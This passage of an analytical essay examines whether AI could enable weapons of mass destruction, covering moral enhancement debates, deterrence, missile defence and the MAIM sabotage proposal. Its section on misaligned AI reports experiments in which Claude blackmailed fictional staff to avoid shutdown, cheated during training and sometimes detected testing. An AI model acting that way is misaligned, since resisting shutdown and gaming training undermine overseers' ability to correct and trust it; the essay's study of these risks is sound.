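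Checking is also much more reliable in mathematics. The proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, which gives a model a clear signal to learn from and lets people trust an argument they have not read. Without such a check, AI still makes ordinary mistakes. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a computer-checked proof, because of a sign error. An engineer who built a weapon from a design with a sign error might not discover the error until the weapon failed.

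A third difference is that mathematicians publish their work, so an AI can learn from centuries of proofs. Governments keep the results of weapons tests secret, and those results contain much of what designers know about how real devices behave. A government could train a model on its own archive. Others might use AI to steal that archive, and then skill at hacking would help with physical weapons after all. Soviet spies at Los Alamos saved their country's bomb designers perhaps a year or two, but the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors and plants.

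AI could still help people develop physical weapons despite these differences. Much of weapons engineering is calculation and programming, which AI already does well, and the antibiotic and virus projects show that it can succeed with a few dozen or a few hundred physical tests when good data exist. The evidence is weakest that AI could invent the kind of weapon Matheny's sentence suggests, a device unlike any that people have built. Better evidence would be a new kind of peaceful machine, such as an engine or a reactor, that AI designed and that worked after only two or three prototypes.

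## Who would use such a weapon

The use premise requires a willing attacker as well as a failure of defence and deterrence. Philosophers have argued about willing attackers since 2008, when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that making people cleverer would be dangerous unless they also became morally better. They called for moral enhancement, which involves using biomedical or other methods to make people less inclined to do serious harm.

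### Persson and Savulescu's argument

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the argument's five main claims before attacking them. In brief, they are:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups, or even single people, harm millions with nuclear, biological or other weapons.
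3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do this, a population as large as ours is bound to include some of them, unless moral enhancement becomes widespread.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement arrives.

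This argument assumes much less than Matheny's sentence does. Nobody has to invent a new kind of weapon, because the second claim holds if existing kinds become easier to make. The attacker does not have to be clever either, because knowledge spreads, as Joy had already warned. Persson and Savulescu concluded only that there was a reason not to support cognitive enhancement for now. They accepted that cleverer scientists might protect us from epidemics and asteroids, and did not try to settle which consideration matters more.

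Harris thinks the first claim is "manifestly absurd". In December 2009 a passenger and the cabin crew overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner over Detroit, and probably saved about 290 people within moments. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and still saves lives every year.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that a rescue is possible only when someone is already in danger. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many people. A life depends on many conditions holding at once, and disrupting just one can end it. Eradicating smallpox, by contrast, took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country.

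They are right about opportunities. But an attacker also has to get past defences that may have been in place for years, and one vaccine or one police force can protect against many attackers. The example of the driver also shows how much depends on whether people want to do harm. There are more than a billion cars, and people very rarely drive them into crowds on purpose.

### The willing and the able

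The second and third claims are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose one person in 100 million would be willing to use a weapon of mass destruction, or 80 people in a population of 8 billion. Suppose also that one person in a million is able to make such a weapon, and that willing people are as likely as anyone else to have this ability. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is then 80 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.00008.

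If better science raises the share of able people to one in a thousand, the expected number of people both willing and able rises to 0.08, so the chance that at least one exists is about 8 per cent. Moral enhancement that halved the number of willing people would reduce the expected number to 0.04, still 500 times its starting value. It would have to make willing people a thousand times rarer to cancel the whole increase.

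More generally,

expected attackers = population × share who are willing × share of the willing who are able.

The last factor is hard to estimate because people who want to use such a weapon may be more or less likely than others to be able to make one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suspects that they are less likely. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, discipline and a promising career to lose, while the disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the patience to learn how. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner this ability by guiding them through the work.

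Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician, and Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, was a biodefence researcher. In a passage that Axios quotes, he also mentions evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. The link is therefore probably loose, but even a loose link would have offered some protection.

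| Case | Willing people | Share of the willing who are able | Expected attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is rare and unrelated to will | 80 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00008 |
| Skill is ten times rarer among the willing | 80 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.000008 |
| Skill spreads to one person in a thousand | 80 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.08 |
| The same, with half as many willing | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 |
| Anyone can rent the skill, and a tenth of the willing manage to | 80 | 1 in 10 | 8 |

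The bottom row is closest to what Amodei fears. If an AI system could supply the skill, people who wanted to kill would seek it out, so it would not spread at random. Eight attackers would also be hard for any defence to stop. Even if the authorities had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

Nobody knows how many people would be willing to use such a weapon, and the estimate of one in 100 million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, whether from despair, delusion or a private system of belief. But they judge terrorists extremely unlikely to do so, at least in the near to medium term.

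The table omits one of their reasons, which is that an attack on that scale would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, and every member of the group would have to want it. Eighty people scattered across the world would have to find one another and agree on a plan without alerting the police. An AI system that did the work of these collaborators would remove much of this protection.

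People's willingness to use a weapon also depends on whom it would harm. Somebody who hates one ethnic group may not want to start a plague that would kill his own family. In the passage that Axios quotes, Amodei worries that advances in biology may make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry, which would give such a person a reason he now lacks to use a biological weapon.

### How much moral enhancement could achieve

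Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. They argue that biomedical treatment could influence both traits because both have a biological basis. As evidence, they cite similarities between identical twins and the greater empathy and lower violence of women. They suggest, among other things, making men in general more like the men who are less aggressive and more empathetic.

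Murder rates give a rough idea of what success with this suggestion might look like. Men commit about nine in ten of the world's murders. If men killed as rarely as women do, 100 murders would become 20. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but only a fivefold reduction. If willingness to commit mass murder fell by the same proportion, the expected number of attackers in the third row of the table would drop from 0.08 to 0.016, which is still 200 times the figure in the first row.

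No such treatment exists. In their 2012 book, *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu discuss the hormone oxytocin and a common class of antidepressants. But they concede that no biomedical treatments with sufficiently precise moral effects have been discovered, and "perhaps they never will be" (quoted in Andersson, *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To*).

Harris objects that moral enhancement, even if it worked, would not eliminate the risk that concerns Persson and Savulescu. A single malevolent person could pose that risk, and moral enhancement would at best reduce malevolence. It would also do little about incompetence. Harris cites Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots and that just one could be too many.

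Accidents could matter more than malice. If one person in a thousand had the skill, 8 million people would have it. Suppose that one in a thousand of those worked with something dangerous, and that one in 10,000 of these workers caused a catastrophe by mistake. The expected number of catastrophes would be 0.8, ten times the expected number of attackers. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence may be as much of a problem as malice. They claim that moral enhancement is necessary but need not be sufficient.

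In 2008 Persson and Savulescu concluded that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need it would be the least likely to volunteer. Gibson reports in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) that they have since moved away from this position. The philosopher Vojin Rakić had objected that compulsion would destroy the freedom that makes human life distinctive, and would therefore itself be a catastrophe. Andersson adds that the officials running the programme would have the same moral defects as everyone else. A commenter pointed out that parents and teachers have moral defects too, so a similar objection would apply to ordinary moral education.

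Gibson hopes to avoid the need for compulsion by applying the idea of herd immunity. A disease dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average, which can happen before everyone is immune. Immoral behaviour also spreads from person to person, so morally enhancing enough volunteers might protect those who refuse it. If each convert to a violent movement normally recruited two more, the movement would shrink once more than half of the potential recruits were immune.

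This could work against movements that depend on recruitment. It would do much less to stop people who act on a private delusion, because they did not get the idea from anyone else. We also can't expect the 80 people who matter most to volunteer, though a high-security laboratory could require its staff to have the treatment, which would have covered a man like Ivins.

### Freedom and good intentions

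Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He quotes Milton's God, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing.

Persson and Savulescu answer that moral enhancement would not reduce freedom on either of the usual accounts of it. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine their choices, moral enhancement would add one more cause, and people would act as the most virtuous among us already do. If people are free because nothing fully determines their choices, moral enhancement could not fully determine them either.

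This answer covers a treatment that improves motives, but not one that blocks actions. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend a thought experiment about a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mind and alters the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape. They admit it would take away some freedom, but think the victims' lives are worth more. They do not count it as moral enhancement, because it improves nobody's motives, and they do not expect anyone to build it.

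In his reply, *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris distinguishes between making people behave more morally and making them more motivated to be moral. The distinction matters here because some people who want to destroy the world believe they would be doing good. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss a strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality consists in reducing suffering. Someone who held this strict form could see ending all human life as altruistic, and a drug that only increased compassion might make such a person more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu can reply that they consider sound judgement necessary as well as sympathy. But this makes moral enhancement harder, because a drug would have to leave people open to good arguments, and somebody would still have to persuade them.

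### Which enhancement should come first

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu conceded that effective moral enhancement would require significant scientific advances. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, saw a dilemma in this. Faster science might give a wicked minority the means to destroy us, but without it nobody would discover how to make that minority less wicked. She thinks Persson and Savulescu overstate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits, and that cognitive enhancement could save us.

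They replied to her that even a slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. *The current debate*, a later paper, largely accepts that defence but finds that it leaves the dilemma unanswered, and proposes combining cognitive and moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu come closest to an answer in their 2011 reply to Harris. They say it would hardly be coherent to hold back cognitive enhancement that scientists might need to develop moral enhancement in time, and they ask why we cannot have both. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the original warning's practical force, because cognitive enhancement would go ahead in the hope that moral enhancement arrived before the weapons.

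Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether cognitive enhancement can be separated from moral enhancement. They hold that improving a mind means helping it flourish, and that a flourishing mind has wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine a man who memorises sports statistics until he can no longer manage his friendships or daily decisions. He knows more than most people, but his mind is not flourishing. Most philosophers who write about wisdom hold that a wise person cannot be wicked, so an enhancement that produced wisdom would also be a moral one. Morality also depends on thought. Anger at an injustice, for example, involves the judgement that somebody has done wrong.

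If Carter and Gordon are right, true cognitive enhancement is safer than Persson and Savulescu feared. But the danger comes from technical skill, and a drug could improve someone's memory and concentration without making him wise. He would be just as dangerous if we called the result something other than cognitive enhancement. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. They would judge each proposed enhancement by its likely effects, including whether it would encourage people to treat one another better and whether it would make destructive technology more likely.

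In 2023, Gordon returned to the problem with a different co-author, Ragonese, in the journal that had published the original argument. Their paper, *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, proposes two stages. Regulators would at first give new cognitive enhancements only to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once these scientists had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone could have it, and only those who accepted it could have cognitive enhancement too. Both would be voluntary.

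One objection is that a scientist in the first stage might be wicked. Gordon and Ragonese reply that a small, carefully chosen group is very unlikely to include a wicked person, and they would add psychological screening. If one person in 100 million is willing to commit mass murder, a group of 1,000 scientists has only a one in 100,000 chance of including such a person, even without screening. The case of Ivins suggests that lesser attacks are a more realistic worry.

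Leaks are a bigger problem. Students already buy stimulants without a prescription, and a drug that made scientists much cleverer would be worth far more. Gordon and Ragonese admit this risk, but think the dangers of having no moral enhancement outweigh it. Their scheme also assumes that people gain ability through changes to their brains. If they gain it by renting an AI system instead, as Amodei expects, no clinic can require moral enhancement first. The nearest equivalent is a company that refuses to let its model be used for weapons work.

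### Small groups

Most terrorists want something from other people, such as territory, a change of government or the release of prisoners, so they have no use for a weapon that kills everybody. The exceptions differ in their aims. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* separates attackers' aims from their motives and lists four possible aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction.

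Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of ideology that might unite a group for such a purpose. Some religious groups and cults, including Aum Shinrikyo, believe that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Some radical environmentalists see humanity as a disease of the planet. The third is the negative utilitarianism described above, which no known violent group has adopted.

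These beliefs affect the choice of weapon. RISE, an environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries, so a weapon that ruined the biosphere would have been useless to it. Such a weapon would also be useless to any environmentalist who wanted animals to survive. Aum hoped to set off a great war, and an ordinary weapon in the right place might have been enough to do that. Small groups therefore have more reason to want a weapon that is easy to make than one that is more destructive than any before it.

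### A misaligned AI system

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could use a weapon for reasons quite unlike a terrorist's. IEET's *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* suggests that a machine might be hostile to us or merely indifferent. An indifferent machine would have reason to attack people only if they were in its way, for example because they could switch it off or held resources it needed.

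Nobody has seen an AI system attempt mass murder, but some have behaved in milder but still worrying ways in experiments. Amodei describes a test in which Claude, told that it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Other developers' leading models often did the same. In another experiment, Claude cheated during training after researchers told it not to, then behaved destructively in other ways, apparently because it had concluded that it was a "bad person". The researchers solved this by telling it that cheating was allowed.

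Critics object that such experiments practically invite the model to misbehave. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar, unnoticed traps, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. Testing may not reveal the traps, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect that it was being tested. He still rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, or even the default outcome.

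The calculation about willing and able people changes for machines, because copies of one AI model are nearly identical. Eight billion people vary so much that a few are almost certain to be willing, and the rest can resist them. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of being willing to attack, and a million copies are running. The expected number of willing copies is 1,000, but most likely none are willing, and otherwise all million are. Amodei adds that rival companies use similar training methods, so their models might fail in the same way at the same time. Every copy would also have the same skills, so ability would not be scarce among the willing.

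### States

A forum post, *the map of agents which may create x risks*, lists superpowers among the agents that already have the technology to destroy humanity. Governments want weapons to feel safe, coerce others or win wars, and they can often achieve the first two without firing anything. They also have populations and territory to lose. A contagious disease that could spread back to its owner's cities is a poor weapon for these purposes, though the Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

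A state's willingness to use such a weapon depends more on circumstances than on rare wickedness. Leaders who would never start a nuclear war in an ordinary year might do so if they believed an attack was already on its way. No state has used a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since Nagasaki. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of going that long without nuclear use would have been less than 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 44 per cent, so the record does not rule out a risk of that size.

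The closest precedent for a single owner of a uniquely powerful weapon is the United States in the summer of 1945. It tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July, while at war with Japan, which had no such weapon. Three weeks later it dropped one on Hiroshima, and three days after that another on Nagasaki. It then kept its monopoly for four years without using the bomb again, even when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin.

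## Whether a new weapon would give one side a decisive advantage

The United States did not dominate the world while it alone had the atomic bomb. It could not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and it responded to the Berlin blockade by flying in food and coal for nearly a year. Many people who write about AI nevertheless expect a lead in machine intelligence to let one country impose its will on the rest. They usually have in mind a weapon or arsenal that would give a greater advantage than the bomb did.

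### Wonder weapons

Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, calls such an invention a "wonder weapon". *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, puts it first on a list of five problems he drew up with his colleague Joel Predd. The others are a broader shift in the balance of power, non-experts gaining the ability to make terrible weapons, AI systems acting on their own, and instability during the race to build them.

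Mitre's example is an AI system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer defences that one attack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace. He calls this a "splendid first cyber strike". The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. The cyber version is much weaker, because a country that could no longer strike back in cyberspace would still have its missiles.

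In the video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre lists "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" among the things the government should look for, but he did not claim to know how anyone would get one. He also told the senators that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than being first to a breakthrough. Tanks are a good example. Britain sent the first ones into battle in 1916, but Germany made far better use of them in 1940.

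Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is much more confident. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he predicts that superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition fought Iraq with technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

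Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The arithmetic works if weapons improve ten times faster than before, since a lead of two or three years would then equal 20 or 30 years at the old pace. If testing and building held the speed-up to 1.43 times, as in the earlier example of a 100-month project, the same advantage would require a lead of 14 to 21 years. The coalition's crews had also trained for years on equipment that factories had already delivered. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though Aschenbrenner believes even those would not save a country that fell behind.

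### What the American monopoly lacked

For a new weapon to give its owner a decisive advantage over other major powers, five conditions would have to hold.

1. Lead: the owner has the weapon long enough before its rivals do.
2. Secrecy: rivals do not learn enough to copy it, counter it or attack first.
3. Production: the owner can make and deploy enough of it.
4. Disarmament: the weapon removes the enemy's power to retaliate.
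5. Will: the owner's leaders are prepared to act.

The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and its leaders had expected a longer lead. In 1948 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first bomb in mid-1953, but the test came in August 1949. By then, the bombing of Hiroshima had shown the world that a bomb was possible, and Soviet spies had passed on much of the design.

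The United States built atomic bombs more slowly than most people outside the government realised. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 a year after that. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Even if every bomb had reached its target, the Soviet army would still have been in the middle of Europe, and Western planners feared it could reach the Atlantic coast within weeks.

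In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment put more weight on American leaders' reluctance to use the bomb. He said they doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Some people did want to exploit the nuclear monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while it lacked the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues mention his case when they discuss preventive war.

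The American nuclear monopoly shows that a revolutionary weapon is not enough by itself to give a decisive advantage. It is much weaker evidence of what a state would do if it met all five conditions, because the United States clearly met only the first, and for less time than it expected. It had already used atomic bombs against Japan, which could not retaliate with its own.

### Finding, silencing or stopping the enemy's missiles

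Nuclear weapons now make it very hard for one side to disarm the other. A state has a "second-strike capability" if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack for it to retaliate with devastating effect. As long as two states both have this capability, attacking first is suicidal. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that the American economy is almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can rarely make North Korea do anything.

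The political scientist James Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins. He says a conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

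Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, consider three ways AI might remove a country's second-strike capability. It might find all the country's weapons so that an attacker could destroy them, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or help shoot down the missiles that survived.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. A navy could respond by jamming the sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its real ones in guarded waters near home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that they could patrol Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, though a lake is a much smaller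 place to search.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for them, and an attacker with a smaller area to target would need fewer warheads. But the two countries can move the trucks under cloud cover, hide them in tunnels, hang nets over roads and build decoys. Most of these measures are cheap, so a country could protect itself without having AI as good as its enemy's.

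An attacker who is almost certain to destroy any given weapon can still have a poor chance of destroying them all. The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 20 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 0.003 per cent | Practically none |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 37 per cent | 5 per cent |
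| 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent | 74 per cent |

If failures came in clusters, perhaps because one kind of decoy fooled every sensor, complete success would be more likely than the table suggests, but a failure would be much worse. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker would also have to trust the percentages without a realistic test, and Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of success for an operation with thousands of untried steps.

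Disabling the command system looks more promising for an attacker, because much of the work would be hacking. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, and the hardest to assess. But the American system has more than 150 parts, some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and attackers cannot rehearse on the real network without risking discovery. Retaliation also may not require an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to set off retaliation if its leaders died.

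Missile defence has to track and hit objects that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner is encouraged that Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of some 300 Iranian missiles and drones one night in 2024. Those carried ordinary explosives, so the three or so that got through did little harm, whereas three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities.

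Even a perfect shield would leave other ways to attack. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into enemy territory in advance. He thinks only something like mind control could rule out every such method. He compares the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along, because if a superintelligence can do anything we imagine, no policy could counter it.

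### If one side could build far more cheaply

The best recent reply to these doubts is Pimpale (2026). *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that physics has never ruled out a disarming strike, but the surveillance and defences it requires have been too expensive. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI might make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the country that leads in AI. That country could then afford large numbers of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

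In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the attacker would have to spend more. But that would take a hundredfold fall in price, and the tenfold fall Pimpale forecasts would only make the two costs equal. Even with interceptors at $100,000, if each missile released ten convincing decoys that cost almost nothing, the defender would need 11 interceptors, costing $1.1 million, to be sure of stopping one warhead.

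The accounts of two rocket companies, which Pimpale uses, also suggest a smaller saving. Research and administration make up 49 to 69 per cent of the companies' spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale replies that parts are expensive because their prices also include research and administration. For example, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its components cost a few thousand. That is a fair point, and robots could lower costs further, but a tenfold saving requires nearly everything to get cheaper, including the physical work.

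Pimpale's argument also concerns leaders' willingness to attack. Very accurate missiles could destroy silos using small warheads that produce little fallout, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Leaders might then consider an attack they would otherwise never order.

A country would struggle to build all this in secret, because rivals can see satellites and interceptors going up. They could build more missiles in response, or attack before the system was ready. Software improvements are easier to hide. Winter-Levy worries about AI that suddenly gets much better at interpreting intelligence a government already collects, since rivals might not know that anything had changed. In a milder precedent from the Cold War, the US Navy was for some years better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, though it never had a way to destroy them all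 at once.

How many of the enemy's weapons a first strike would have to destroy is partly a political question. Many scholars think destroying 90 per cent would hardly matter, because retaliation with the remaining 10 per cent would be catastrophic. But American policymakers have long thought it worth trying to lose two cities rather than twenty. A president who took that view might accept odds that others would consider mad, most likely in a crisis, when the choice seemed to be between striking first and being struck.

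Fear of a breakthrough could do harm even if none came. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on stability depends on how confident states are that they would be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a reliable way to find submarines could erode that confidence. Worried governments might build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as their sensors indicated an attack. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also increases the risk of an accidental war.

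### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

If states fear a decisive weapon, they may attack the project that could produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues base a strategy on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power would threaten to disable any rival project that sought dominance. It could start by secretly sabotaging training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Knowing this, no government would try to build a superintelligence alone. The strategy also covers the danger that a rival loses control of its AI, which would threaten everyone.

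They recommend making the threat more stable by agreeing in advance how attacks would escalate, putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so managing the impulse is better than ignoring it.

Deterrence needs a threshold that all sides can recognize. Hendrycks has suggested setting it at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects would be noticeable and would take months to produce a superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that automation advances in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Events since then have supported this objection. By August 2026, OpenAI's research agents were running for more hours than its researchers worked, but nobody could name the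 day a threshold had been crossed.

Monitoring a rival is also hard. Spies can count missiles, but much of the progress in AI is in code. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI calls relying on them circular, because a state would need a credible threat to obtain inspections and would need inspections to make its threat credible.

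Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, and both kept going, but more slowly. A delay of a few months is a weak deterrent to a government that expects the winner to rule the world, but it could matter a great deal if its rival were only a few months behind.

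Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be permanently ready to do so. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, asks whether Hendrycks and colleagues are predicting this arrangement or recommending it. The prediction that frightened states will attempt sabotage is quite believable, but the argument for MAIM as a way to achieve stability is much weaker.

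### Whether speed makes the race safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Governments that cannot tell how much progress a rival has made tend to assume the worst. A faster and more open race would shorten that period, and the resulting systems might help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold.

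Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, replies in the same collection that speed is the problem, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and a state that thought its deterrent was about to fail might attack. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks far too long. Her argument also depends on openness, and developers have so far moved quickly without being very open. Anthropic, for example, published the METR assessment of its progress only after removing most of the best evidence.

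Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would gather better intelligence about each other's AI projects, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and promise not to attack those projects. Above all, each would harden its power grids, computer networks and AI sites so that a surprise attack could not cripple it. He concedes that a promise alone would not remove much suspicion. Unlike MAIM's threats, the hardening would be useful whether or not the other side kept its word.

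His plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives anyone dominance. Progress is already uneven, since AI can make new discoveries in mathematics but still falls short of an ordinary employee. But even if overall progress is gradual, AI could suddenly improve at the one skill that matters. Two AI companies found weaknesses in widely used codes before the public knew of them, and a government that made the same discovery might have kept it secret.

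### When defenders gain as much

Better minds would help defenders as well as attackers. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that new technologies in general may tempt a state to strike first, but that its adversaries may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance.

Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year and a defence stops 90 per cent of them, so one succeeds. If AI lets attackers make 100 attempts and improves the defence to 99 per cent, one still succeeds. The gains cancel out only if both sides have similar AI at about the same time and the defender can deploy its improvements as quickly as the attacker. If the defence stayed at 90 per cent for a year while engineers installed the improvements, ten of the 100 attacks would succeed.

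Access may be the easier requirement for the leading powers to meet. OpenAI matched Anthropic's record model within days in November 2026, and a lead that short would be useless for most weapons. Small countries, hospitals and water companies are much further behind. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the software running essential services is repaired slowly, and are also pessimistic about defence against pathogens.

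Fearon guesses that defenders would gain more than attackers in conventional war. Soldiers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and drones make them easier to hit, as both armies in Ukraine have found. He also expects hacking to make commanders less sure that their own equipment will work. If that doubt affected both sides equally, it would mildly discourage attacks, because an invasion is usually harder to coordinate than a defence.

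A state can deter a nuclear attack even if its AI is worse than the attacker's. Only a few of its warheads need to get through in retaliation, so camouflage nets and decoys can offset sensors that cost vastly more. A terrorist with an engineered pathogen has a similar advantage, because one release may be enough and he has no cities that others could threaten in return.

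## What has been proposed

A response to the argument needs to defeat only one of its five premises. No policy can change which weapons physics allows, so the proposals try to stop or slow the growth of machine intelligence, make dangerous inventions harder to find or build, or stop people from using them.

### Giving up the research

In 2000, Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up some kinds of knowledge. He reached this conclusion by rejecting the alternatives. He thought moving into space would leave most people behind and might take the danger along. Drexler had suggested defending against replicators with something like an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared it would attack the biosphere itself. He expected shields against robots and engineered diseases to come too late, or to be as dangerous as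 the threats.

His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. These weapons took great effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer without them. A treaty banning them followed in 1972, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. So a country can sensibly give up a weapon it doesn't need, but its rivals may not do the same.

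Joy knew that checking would be difficult, especially where forbidden work looks like legitimate work. He accepted that inspections would reduce people's privacy and expose some company secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers but not about how much technology to give up. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it results from a long trend towards smaller machines that countless separate projects pursue. He also argued that abandoning the whole field would push it underground, leave the expertise to the least responsible people, and deny treatments to the sick.

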